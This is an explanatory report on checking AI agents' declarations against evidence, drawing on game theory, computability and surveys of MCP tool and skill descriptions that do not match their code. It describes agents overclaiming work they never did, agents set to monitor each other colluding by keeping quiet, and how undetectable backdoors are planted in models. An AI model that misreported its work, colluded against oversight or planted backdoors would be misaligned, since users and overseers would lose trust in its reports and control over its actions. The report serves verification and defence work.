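# Declared Intentions and Verified Behaviour in AI Agents

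## Declarations, reasoning traces and checks

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions such as searching a database, editing a file, sending a message or buying a ticket. Most of what people know about an agent comes from text written by the agent or the company that built it. The company publishes a description of what the agent is for and what it may do. The model writes out some reasoning before it acts, and at the end it reports what it has done. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, reports that agents already run transactions and workflows across company boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision. A customer or bank that wrongly accepts what an agent or its company has written may discover the mistake only after losing money.

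A *declaration* is any statement by an agent or its developer about the agent's purpose, abilities, limits, reasons or past actions. *Verification* means establishing a claim with evidence that does not depend on the word of whoever made it. Asking an agent whether it did the work is therefore not verification, because the answer is another declaration from the same source.

### How an agent reads, reasons and acts

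A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, meaning a word or a fragment of one. It writes by drawing a token from its prediction, adding it to the text and repeating the step. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) points out two consequences. Because the draw is random, the same input can produce different outputs. And because the model's parameters stay fixed during use, it keeps no memory between conversations unless another program supplies notes from earlier ones. So a test of one session does not establish how the model will behave in the next, and a model's statement about last week's work can be no more reliable than the notes it has been given.

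The model only produces text. A second program, the *harness*, turns that text into action. It assembles the model's input, which includes standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model then writes, in a fixed format, the name of a tool and the details to pass to it. The harness executes that call, appends the result to the input and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. One pass from the first instruction to the final answer is a *run*, and the record of its messages, tool calls and results is the *log*. This loop makes the system an agent. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, lists five operations in the loop: perceiving, keeping track of state, deciding, acting and adjusting to feedback. A fixed script that never revises its behaviour is not an agent by that definition.

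The model learns what its tools do from a *manifest*, a structured file that describes a tool or an agent to the programs and people that might use it. Tool descriptions, skill files and agent cards are all manifests. An agent card lists an agent's skills and address under the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol. Many tools reach agents through another standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) specifies that the harness asks a server for its list of tools and receives, for each one, a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema of the inputs it accepts and, optionally, annotations about its behaviour. That text then goes to the model. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Define tools* describes how the company's interface builds a special set of instructions for the model from the tool definitions. The model ordinarily sees a tool's description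 but not its code, so a false description misleads both the person who approves the tool and the model that selects it. The list of tools can also change over time, and the specification recommends but does not require that the server notify its users when it does.

A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer or action. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the model writes three lines of division before replying. In an agent, this text can also appear between tool calls. Outsiders rarely see the original. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and its current models hide even that unless the developer asks for it. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and offers summaries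 on request. A customer who reads a "trace" is therefore usually reading one model's summary of another's text. Experiments are needed to determine whether the original is *faithful*, meaning that it accurately represents what produced the answer.

### An invented travel agent

In an invented example, a travel company offers a flight agent whose manifest labels it "read-only", meaning that it looks things up and changes nothing. A customer asks for a flight from Lisbon to Oslo. The agent's reasoning trace includes the sentence "I will compare fares at three airlines and take the lowest." Its final message reads, "I have booked the cheapest flight, at 142 euros."

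| Declaration | Who makes it, and when | What it is about | What could test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifest: "read-only" | The developer, months before the request | Abilities | The code and the permissions on the agent's accounts |
| Trace: "I will compare fares…" | The model, during the run, before it acts | Reasons and plans | The log, for the searches; the log cannot show what decided the choice |
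| Final message: "I have booked the cheapest…" | The model, at the end of the run | Past actions | The airline's booking record and the fares on sale at that moment |

The manifest and the final message cannot both be true, because a booking changes the airline's records. This contradiction is clear without outside evidence, but it does not show which of the two is false. The agent may have a booking ability that its manifest omits, or it may have booked nothing. Agreement between the two would have established little more, because the model's information about its own abilities comes largely from the manifest, and its messages may simply repeat it.

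The sentence in the trace needs more care because it contains both a plan and a reason. If the log contains three fare searches, the agent carried out the comparison. But those searches don't show why it chose the airline, which it may have picked because it was listed first in the results.

MCP has a flag similar to the "read-only" label. A tool's author can set readOnlyHint to indicate that the tool does not modify its environment, and a client program may then skip asking the user to confirm. While the flags were being designed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use information it could not trust. The designers decided to call every such flag a hint, tell clients to distrust hints by default, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. A tool with no flags counts as one that can make destructive changes. Model Context Protocol's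 reference page, *Class ToolAnnotations*, warns that the hints are not guaranteed to describe a tool faithfully, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project concedes in a blog post that a server can set the read-only flag and still delete the user's files. The project advises anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox, an environment that blocks forbidden actions whatever the tool attempts. For the travel agent, that would mean using an airline account with no permission to book.

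### Four questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether the travel agent is "trustworthy" or "verified" may be asking any of four questions, and each needs its own evidence.

- Who is speaking? A digital signature on the manifest or message, which the reader checks against a key known to belong to the travel company, would answer this, and some agent cards carry one.
- What software is running? A signed statement from the hardware about which program it has loaded would answer this, for instance from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a computer that can vouch for its own contents.
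- What did it do? Records that the agent cannot write or alter, such as the airline's own list of bookings, would answer this.
- What is it aiming at? The best available evidence is the agent's choices across many varied situations, above all those where the stated aim and a rival aim call for different actions, together with readings of the model's internal states.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model (the trained parameters), the agent (the model with its instructions and tools), the workload (the particular process running on a server) and the delegated authority (the permission granted by a person or company). Many companies can run the same model with quite different instructions, and one agent can run as thousands of processes at once. A credential for the process shows that a known program is communicating, but it doesn't guarantee what the program will do next. Otsuka and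 colleagues attribute this partly to the models' randomness, since identical inputs can lead to different actions.

Good answers to some of the questions can still leave the customer at risk from the others. The signature may be genuine and the program exactly the one the company published, but that program may still book flights without asking. A complete record of the agent's actions would show the booking but not the agent's aim. One cheap ticket is equally consistent with an agent that tries to save the customer money and one that favours a partner airline which happened to be cheapest that day.

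In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a proposal from the company Genupixel Technology, Zhou (2026) makes a related division, asking for separate guarantees about what an agent can do, whether it ran the computation it declared, and what happened in its interactions with others. Zhou argues that none of these guarantees can replace the others. For example, a TEE may attest to an agent's program while the agent acquires new tools undetected. The three requirements correspond roughly to the questions about software and past actions, and do not cover aims.

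### False declarations without lies

A declaration can be false even if nobody meant to deceive. Outdated documentation is probably a common cause. The travel company's developer may have written "read-only" when the agent could only search, and a colleague may have added booking later without updating the file. Zhou describes a similar problem with an agent certified for two tools, a code generator and a test runner. The agent adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace, and its credentials remain valid under the existing schemes that Zhou reviews.

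Poor self-knowledge is another cause. The airline's system may have returned "seat held", and the model may have reported this as "booked". The model may also give a wrong account of why it chose one flight over another. People do this too. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a paper on when a machine's reports about itself count as evidence, cites a 1977 finding by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson that people confidently explain their own behaviour even when the explanation cannot reflect the real cause.

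A statement that was accurate when the model wrote it may also become inaccurate because circumstances change. For example, the agent may plan to compare three airlines but compare only two because one airline's site fails. Or a cheaper fare may go on sale between the search and the final message, so the fare the agent reports as "cheapest" no longer is.

Declarations can also be deliberately false. A developer might label a booking tool "read-only" so that client programs skip the confirmation step. Some false statements are also hard to test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives the example of an agent that falsely claims it cannot tell two things apart. The agent can behave as though the claim were true, and no test of its behaviour will then refute it. A suitable test would, however, expose an agent that falsely claimed it could tell them apart.

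The customer who relied on "read-only" has an unwanted ticket in every one of these cases, so a check is worth having whatever the cause. The cause matters when someone later has to decide whether to correct a file, redesign a tool or stop dealing with the company. Researchers can also measure false declarations without settling the motive. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) count an agent as overclaiming when its final response asserts an action, or a degree of completion, that the evidence in its own context contradicts. An agent that says it read a file it never opened is overclaiming, and the definition "requires no inference about intent". They distinguish overclaiming from hallucination, which researchers judge against the input or general knowledge, and from unfaithful reasoning, which leaves out what drove an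 answer. They also distinguish their work from studies of strategic deception, which give the model a goal to protect or a misdeed to hide.

### What a check establishes and what it takes for granted

Checks on AI agents are supposed to provide *assurance*, a term used in security engineering. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a definition of *security assurance* as grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved. It describes an *assurance case* as an auditable document that ties a claim to argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. For AI agents, a suitable definition of assurance is justified confidence in a stated claim, given the evidence and the check's *trust assumptions*, the things it takes for granted. For every kind of evidence about agents, anyone who cites a check should therefore be able to name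 the claim it establishes and the trust assumptions it rests on.

*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) illustrates this rule. It proposes placing a small program between the agent and its tools. For every call, the program records the tool's name, the time, and a cryptographic hash of the inputs and of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. A separate component signs the record, producing a receipt for what the system executed, regardless of what the agent later writes about it. If the travel agent used such a system, a receipt could establish that it sent a particular booking request at 10:02 and received a particular reply. This assumes that the signing key is secret, the clock is right, and the agent can reach the airline only through the recording program. The receipt would not establish that a seat exists. If the airline's system replied "confirmed"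 by mistake, the receipt would accurately record that false reply. To find out whether the seat exists, the customer would have to check the airline's bookings, which means trusting the airline.

The same check can establish different things for different tools. To catch agents that gain tools unnoticed, Zhou proposes putting a hash of the agent's whole tool list in its certificate and refusing access when the current list no longer matches. For open-source tools, the hash covers the source code, so a match means that the code is the same. For closed-source tools, it covers only the public description, which consists of the name, version and form of the inputs and outputs. If the travel agent's fare search were a closed-source tool, its supplier could add booking without changing the description, and Zhou's check would still pass.

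## What theory says about statements and about checking them

A declaration is evidence only if agents are less likely to make it when it is false. Take an invented market in which 95% of flight agents comply with a rule against booking without the customer's permission. Every agent, compliant or not, declares that it complies. Bayes' rule gives the probability of compliance (C) once a customer has seen some evidence (E):

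P(C | E) = P(E | C) × P(C) / [P(E | C) × P(C) + P(E | not C) × P(not C)]

If E is the declaration, compliant and non-compliant agents both produce it with probability 1, so the probability that an agent complies stays at 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.05), or 95%. Suppose instead that E is a pass on a test that all compliant agents pass and 60% of the others fail. Non-compliant agents then pass with probability 0.4, and the probability that an agent that passed complies is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.95 / 0.97, or about 97.9%. Out of 1,000 agents, 950 comply and pass, 30 break the rule and fail, and 20 break the rule and pass. A customer who deals only with agents that passed reduces the risk of getting a non-compliant one from 5% to about 2.1%. A second test would reduce it further only if some of those 20 agents failed it.

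The declaration would be as useful as the test if 60% of the non-compliant agents declined to make it. Economists have studied when a party with something to hide would decline to make a false declaration, even though lying carries no penalty.

### Talk that costs nothing

*Cheap talk* is communication that binds nobody, cannot be verified and does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model. A *sender* knows a fact, t, that a *receiver* does not. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver reads it and takes an action, a, that affects them both.

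Suppose that t is the share of a customer's trips that a flight agent can handle reliably, and that any value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The travel company knows t, and the customer chooses a, the share of trips to hand over. The customer's loss is (a − t)², so the customer wants to hand over exactly the share that the agent can handle. The company's loss is (a − t − b)², so it wants a share that is higher by b, the *bias*, perhaps because it earns a commission. This is a model of *cheap talk* because neither loss depends on the message that the company sends.

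Precise reports cannot survive in this model. If the customer believed them, the company would add b to every figure. If the customer then subtracted b, the company would add 2b. Vague reports can survive, because the only exaggeration available may be too big to be worth making. Let the company use two messages, "suits a few trips" when t is below some boundary x, and "suits most trips" when t is above it. The customer's best reply to each is the middle of the range it indicates, so x/2 for the lower message and (1 + x)/2 for the upper. At the boundary the company must be indifferent between the two, which means that its favourite action, x + b, lies halfway between them:

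x + b = x/2 + 1/4, and therefore x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1 the boundary is 0.3, and the customer hands over 15% or 65% of trips. A company whose agent can handle 25% wants the customer to hand over 35%. That is closer to 15% than to 65%, so the company truthfully sends the lower message.

*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of slides for an MIT course, applies the same indifference condition at every boundary, which makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. Three ranges would have lengths of y, y + 4b and y + 8b, which must add up to 1, so y = 1/3 − 4b. At b = 0.1 this is negative, so the parties can use at most two messages. With two messages, the shorter range has length 1/2 − 2b, which must also be positive. If b is 1/4 or more, it is not, and no message from the company can give the customer any information.

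| Bias b | Most messages possible | Boundaries | Customer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

The last row also gives the customer's average loss with no message. So at a bias of 0.1, free and unverifiable talk removes more than 60% of the loss. Sobel and Crawford show that, in general, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences become more alike, provided that they settle on the most informative way of talking. They may not, because every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the sender's words are unrelated to the truth and the receiver rightly ignores them.

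### Which free statements deserve belief

In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) think babbling is an absurd prediction for people who share a language. They argue that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. In their example, a company, Rayco, has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and Sally knows her own ability. If able people enjoy the demanding job and others find it a strain, Sally has no reason to lie, and Rayco can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, Rayco learns nothing from her claim to be able. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signalling* when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true.

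A "read-only" label on a booking tool is not self-signalling, since a careless developer wants customers to believe it just as much as a careful one does. Sobel (2007) states the general condition in *Cheap Talk*, a later set of lecture notes. If every type of sender wants the same response, every type sends whatever message gets it, so cheap talk can't reveal quality. Most declarations about an agent's safety meet this condition. A company's statement that its agent can't handle group bookings is more believable, because a company whose agent could handle them would lose business by making it.

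Comparisons can also be informative. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, so praise for either good alone gives the buyer little information. But the seller can credibly name the better of the two, which raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky questions how robust such results are, because they require the seller to be indifferent between the messages. A slightly higher commission on one good might decide which one the seller recommends.

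A statement about what the speaker will do must pass a further test. It must be what Farrell and Rabin call *self-committing*, meaning that the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to carry it out. "I'm off to Eatery 2", said to a friend who wants to dine together, passes both tests. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, gives a case with many speakers, a hunt that succeeds only if every villager joins. Each villager privately knows how much of a burden joining would be, and without talk, nobody hunts. If the villagers first announce "yes" or "no", those for whom a successful hunt is worth the burden can truthfully answer "yes", and the hunt goes ahead if everyone gives that answer.

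The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case in which talk fails. Farrell and Rabin present it as a joint project in which Susan and Roberto each choose how hard to work (Susan's payoff comes first):

| | Roberto: high effort | Roberto: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| Susan: high effort | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| Susan: low effort | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

Susan and Roberto each gain 1 by slacking, whatever the other does, so they end up with 6 each when they could have had 7. Susan's promise of high effort does not help, because she would like Roberto to believe it whatever she plans, and she has no reason to keep it afterwards.

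All of these models assume that the sender knows the truth, as Sally knows her ability, and picks messages to suit its interests. But an agent that reports "booked" when the airline replied "seat held" may have nothing to gain from the error, and perfectly aligned interests would not have prevented it. Farrell and Rabin also remark that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. Incentives therefore help identify which declarations most need checking, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many are false.

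### Making a false statement expensive

A statement is more credible if the speaker would lose more by making it when it is false than when it is true. Suppose that a travel company promises 100 euros to any customer whose agent books without permission, and that winning a customer's trust is worth 20 euros to the company. A careful company's agent books without permission for 1 customer in 100, and a careless company's agent for 30 in 100. The promise then costs the careful company an average of 1 euro per customer and the careless one 30 euros, so only the careful company gains by making it. Any sum between about 67 and 2,000 euros would have the same effect. With a smaller sum, the careless company would make the promise too, and customers could not use it to tell the two companies apart.

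Economists call this *signalling*, after work by Michael Spence in the 1970s. The classic example is a costly education that less able workers would not find worth getting. The promise of 100 euros works only if the customer can later prove the unauthorised booking and the company can pay, so it postpones the need for a check without removing it.

When senders can prove their quality, even those who would prefer to keep quiet have a reason to disclose it. Sobel considers senders who can each prove that their quality is at least its true level. The best sender does so. The next best doesn't want to be grouped with everyone below, so it offers proof too, and so on until anyone who stays silent is known to be the worst. Sobel concludes that every type reveals its quality. For this to work with AI agents, the proof would have to be easy to give, and customers would have to know that an honest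 company could have given it.

### Programs that read each other

Susan and Roberto could escape their dilemma if each could see how the other was going to decide. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed a way to do this with software. Each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and outputs an action. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

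Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use Tennenholtz's example of a program called CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. In the joint project, cooperating means high effort. If Susan and Roberto both hand in CliqueBot, both programs output "high" and each player gets 7. If Roberto switches to any other program, Susan's CliqueBot outputs "low", which leaves him with 6 for low effort or 5 for high. Both are worse than 7, so he has no reason to switch. This works even though the game is played only once and neither player needs to trust the other's word. Two programs that always output "low" are also an equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

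CliqueBot is fragile because it compares programs' text and ignores what the programs do. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two agents with the same strategy would defect against each other if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. Later programs, such as DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), look at behaviour instead. DupocBot searches for a proof, up to a set length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit it, and it cooperates with a copy of itself even though each program's choice depends on a proof about the other. If a short enough proof of mutual cooperation existed, both copies would find it and cooperate, which would make the proved statement true. By a version of Löb's theorem in logic, that is enough for such a proof to exist, as long as the permitted length is large.

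Programs can also reach cooperation through simulation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one simulated program cooperates outright. That move is then copied back up the chain, so both programs cooperate.

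Each of these results assumes that the code a player reads is the code that will run. Hardware attestation is one way to show this. Matching code would also not be enough for agents built on language models, because even identical agents can act differently.

Duclaux and colleagues relax the assumption of full access and give each program only partial information about its opponent. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation, which they count as a danger. If a company sets two agents to check each other and each is tempted to report the other, the agents are in a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means keeping quiet. The company may therefore be worse off if only the agents can read the code than if nobody can.

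### What no general checker can do

Even if a customer can read an agent's code, no checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever book a flight. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write an agent that runs the checker on its own code, books a flight if the answer is "never books", and does nothing if the answer is "books", so either answer would be wrong.

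Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property. The result does not apply to properties of a program's text, which is why CliqueBot can always check whether it is facing a copy.

The theorem is easy to overread. It is about one method that has to work on all programs, and it leaves several things open:

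- Proofs about a particular program. If an agent's code contains no instruction that can reach a booking system, a short argument shows that it never books. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their proofs about DupocBot and similar programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A few of the results are conditional on open questions about how long certain proofs must be.
- Restricted programs. If an agent must stop after 50 tool calls and can receive only finitely many inputs, a checker could in principle try every case. The obstacle is then size. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10 to the power of 5,000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.
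- Checkers that may answer "don't know". A cautious checker can reject every program that it fails to prove safe, at the price of rejecting some safe ones.
- Prevention. A restricted airline account works whatever the agent's code contains.

Watching an agent can also confirm only one of the two answers. If the agent is going to book a flight on some input, somebody who runs it on that input for long enough will see it happen, but no amount of watching can establish that it never will.

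### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can have faults that even a skilled inspector could not find, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as cryptographers believe. This result goes further than Rice's theorem, which does not rule out finding every fault in a particular model.

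In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a *classifier*, a model that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". The bank tests it on applications the firm has never seen, and the accuracy is as promised. But the firm has planted a *backdoor* and kept a secret key. With the key, the firm can get any refused application approved by slightly changing a few details, such as the last digits of the amount. It could sell that service to applicants.

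Goldwasser and colleagues give two kinds of construction. One uses digital signatures and can plant a backdoor in any classifier. In outline, the firm adds a component that checks whether some low-order digits of the input form a valid signature on the rest, and reverses the decision if they do. Only the holder of the key can produce a valid signature. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs has no feasible way to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This guarantee assumes only that the signature scheme is secure. It does not cover an inspector who has the model's code, who might notice the extra component.

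In the other construction, the firm runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method uses at the start. Even if the bank then examines the finished model, the training data and those random numbers, no efficient algorithm can determine whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for two simple training methods. The proof for the first, called random Fourier features, assumes that it is hard to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the second, which trains networks with a single hidden layer, assumes that it is hard to find a weak pattern hidden in random data. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. If someone found a fast algorithm for one of them, the proof that depends on it would no longer show that the backdoor is undetectable.

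Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Their second construction supports a narrower claim, since it covers only two methods, both much simpler than those behind language models. The results show that a dishonest trainer could plant such a backdoor, but they aren't evidence that anyone has. They do refute the general argument that a model must be safe because competent people had full access and found nothing.

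Many attackers on language models never control the training and can only add poisoned examples, which pair inputs containing a trigger with the response the attacker wants. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that a backdoor installed purely through the labels of such examples cannot have cryptographic protection. If the training procedure can learn the trigger rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction both succeeded with a simple secret rule, and both stayed at chance with a cryptographically hard one. The defender needs examples of the trigger, however, and the result covers reconstructing a known backdoor,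 not discovering that one exists. The limit also does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, because it works through the training randomness.

The remaining option is to make a backdoor useless without finding it. The bank could supply the random numbers itself and demand a proof that the firm trained the model as agreed. Goldwasser and colleagues expect this to be expensive, and hard to apply when the firm also contributes expertise. The bank could also add noise to every application to mask small changes, but only if it knows roughly how large those changes are. The signature-based backdoors can survive a little further training of the model.

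### Intending and predicting

The theory so far treats a declaration as a claim about a fact, either how good an agent is or what its code does. But in its reasoning trace, the invented travel agent makes a declaration about its future conduct: "I will compare fares at three airlines and take the lowest." This kind of declaration can go wrong in more than one way.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, separated expressions of intention from estimates of the future. The same sentence can be either. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam", which a student who has not studied may say as a forecast and one who wants to annoy a parent may say as a plan. For Anscombe, the difference lies in how the speaker would justify the sentence. A forecast needs evidence that the thing will happen, while an expression of intention needs,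 if anything, a reason for doing it, and a listener can ask "Why?" in the sense of "What for?".

Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man shopping from a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if they do not match the basket, the detective corrects the mismatch by changing his list, and the shopper by changing what is in the basket (Thompson, 1998, *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*).

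Suppose the travel agent compares only two airlines. If its sentence was a forecast, it was wrong. If it expressed an intention, the intention was unfulfilled, and the fault is in what the agent did or in the airline's broken website. Anscombe distinguishes an unfulfilled intention from a lie, in which the speaker never had the intention. The log looks the same in all three cases, so a mismatch between plan and log is good evidence that the agent did not do what it wrote, but weak evidence that it was insincere. The "read-only" label is ambiguous in the same way. Once the tool can book, the developer should correct the label if it describes what the tool does, or the tool if the label is a promise to customers.

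Whether a language model has intentions in Anscombe's sense is disputed, but its written plans, like the shopping list, can guide what it does next. The sentence about three airlines, for example, goes back into the model's input for its later steps.

An intention can also rest on a false belief, so an observer can test a declared intention by correcting the belief. Anscombe holds that a person cannot intend to bring about one thing by doing another while accepting that the second will not produce the first. Suppose the travel agent writes that it is using a comparison site to find the customer the lowest fare. The customer then shows it that the site lists only partner airlines, whose fares are higher. An agent with the declared aim should switch to another site. If it accepts the correction but keeps using the same site, the declared aim was probably not guiding its choice.

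## How often published tool descriptions match the code

A tool's description is easier to test than a declared intention, because anyone with the tool's code can compare it with the description. In 2026 several research groups did this for thousands of published tools and skills. Their estimates of the share that are faulty range from about a tenth to two-thirds, mainly because the groups counted different kinds of fault.

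### What the model has to go on

A model that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) chooses between tools by their descriptions, without seeing the code. This makes tools easy to add, but MCP has no built-in way to check whether a description is accurate. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that software descriptions used to be read mainly by people, who could sometimes use their experience to make up for a bad one, whereas an agent acts on the text directly.

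Some descriptions were probably never meant for a model. If a developer leaves out the description, MCP's Python toolkit uses the comment at the top of the tool's function. If there is no comment either, the tool has no description. Shi and colleagues found 2,170 such tools among the 19,200 they collected.

They call a tool inconsistent if at least one of two conditions holds:

- The functions that the description claims differ from the functions that the code performs.
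- Running the code has effects beyond those that the description declares.

Under the first condition, a tool fails if it does less or more than it claims. The second covers only undeclared effects, so a description that warns of an effect that never happens does not meet it. Shi and colleagues divide the first condition into four kinds of mismatch and the second into three. They found all of the following examples in published code, and several of these tools have more than one kind.

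| Kind of mismatch | What the description promises | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Different function | Local weather forecasts | Looks up exchange rates |
| Overclaimed function | Submits an order to an exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking |
| Undeclared function | Echoes a message | Echoes the message and adds a secret key |
| Vague description | "Process some data" | Puts two inputs into a fixed sentence |
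| Undeclared use of resources | Returns a document's text | Also saves intermediate files, which pile up on the disk |
| Undeclared change | Saves generated code to a file | Also changes the file's permissions |
| Undeclared data transfer | Converts a local PDF file to text | Uploads the PDF to an outside service |

The order tool is perhaps the most worrying of these, because a user who read its description carefully would expect a chance to say no.

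### Two opposite questions about each tool

Shi and colleagues built a program called DCIChecker to compare tool descriptions with code on a large scale, without running the tools. For each tool, it collects the main function, the helper functions it calls (up to three levels deep), and any calls that touch sensitive resources such as the network, files or passwords. It then prompts a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge whether the code matches the description.

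The model's accuracy depended heavily on how the question was worded. Shi and colleagues compared its answers with their own judgements on 400 tools. The model missed more than half of the real mismatches when asked whether the description and the code were consistent. It found all of them when asked whether the two were inconsistent, but about a fifth of its alarms were false. DCIChecker therefore uses both questions and accepts the answers if they agree, including on the kind of mismatch. If they differ, DCIChecker uses a third prompt, which includes both sets of reasons, to get a verdict from the model. It needed this third prompt for 153 of the 400 tools.

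The combined method caught 97.5% of the inconsistent tools in the sample (its *recall*), and 96.0% of the tools it flagged were inconsistent (its *precision*).

The recall figure is too high for the full collection. The sample contained 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged, 8 of them wrongly, and 200 that it had passed, 5 of them wrongly. In the full collection, it passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so misses make up a larger share of the inconsistent tools there than in the sample. At the sample's error rates, about 1,830 of the 1,907 tools it flagged are inconsistent, as are about 380 of the 15,123 it passed, which puts its recall at roughly 83%. This estimate rests on only five misses, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

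Four existing security scanners missed most of the 197 inconsistent tools in the sample, each flagging between 5 and 50. An earlier method for comparing MCP descriptions with code, which Shi and colleagues rebuilt from its published account, flagged 90. DCIChecker flagged 192, but the comparison favours it because half of the sample were tools it had already flagged. In a fairer test, on 280 mismatches that Shi and colleagues created deliberately, DCIChecker caught 263 and the earlier method caught 112. DCIChecker did worst on vague descriptions, catching 26 of 40.

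### One tool in ten, one server in three

DCIChecker flagged 1,907 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of the 19,200 in the collection, or 11.20% of the 17,030 that have a description to check. Correcting for DCIChecker's errors would raise the second figure to about 13%. By the same estimate, about 2.5% of the tools it passed are also inconsistent.

The tools came from 2,214 servers, and 775 of them (35%) had at least one flagged tool. If someone connected an agent to three of these servers at random, there would be about a 73% chance that at least one had a flagged tool. However, people do not choose servers at random, and the popular ones may be better maintained.

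About 8% of servers (183) account for 60% of the faulty tools, and the same kind of mismatch tends to recur within a server. Shi and colleagues suggest that tools on one server share code templates and documentation habits. A customer who finds one bad description therefore has good reason to check the server's other tools.

About three-quarters of the mismatches concern what the tool does, and the rest are undeclared side effects. The most common kind is the overclaimed function, at 35.4%. Shi and colleagues think many of these descriptions advertise features that the developer intended to build but never did. They did not investigate whether any developer meant to deceive.

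The survey covers only servers written in Python, which make up nearly 40% of working MCP servers. It compares tool descriptions with the code in public repositories, so a customer who connects to a server operated by someone else can't tell from the survey whether the server is running that code. Hardware attestation is one way to check.

### Undisclosed behaviour in skills

A *skill* is a folder of instructions, often with code, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Its main text file is usually called SKILL.md. In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 4,556 skills with code, collected from Anthropic, OpenAI and two community sites in March 2026. Their question was narrower than Shi and colleagues', because they looked only for security-relevant behaviour that the description left out, and not for described behaviour that the code lacked.

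The omission could be a single operation, such as reading a password, or a *flow*, a path along which data or control passes from one operation to another. Reading a key from the computer's settings and contacting a website are both common, but a skill that passes the key to the website has sent it to somebody else. SkillScope, the program by He et al., therefore finds the sensitive operations in a skill's code and draws a graph of the paths between them. It gives the language model GPT-5 this graph, the full text of SKILL.md and a list of 11 categories of security-relevant behaviour.

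Every description leaves something out, and most omissions are harmless. For example, a skill described as reading local files and producing a summary report has to save the report somewhere, and leaving out the folder's name misleads nobody. He et al. call this a *coarser description* and count it separately. An omission belongs in this category if the missing detail is part of an ability already declared in the description. Typical cases are specific file paths, logging and temporary storage.

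Two of the researchers reviewed all 4,556 skills without seeing each other's judgements or SkillScope's. They found 428 skills (9.4%) whose code went beyond the description. Another 1,106 (24.3%) had descriptions that were only coarser than the code. Counting every difference as a fault would have overstated the rate more than threefold, at about 34%.

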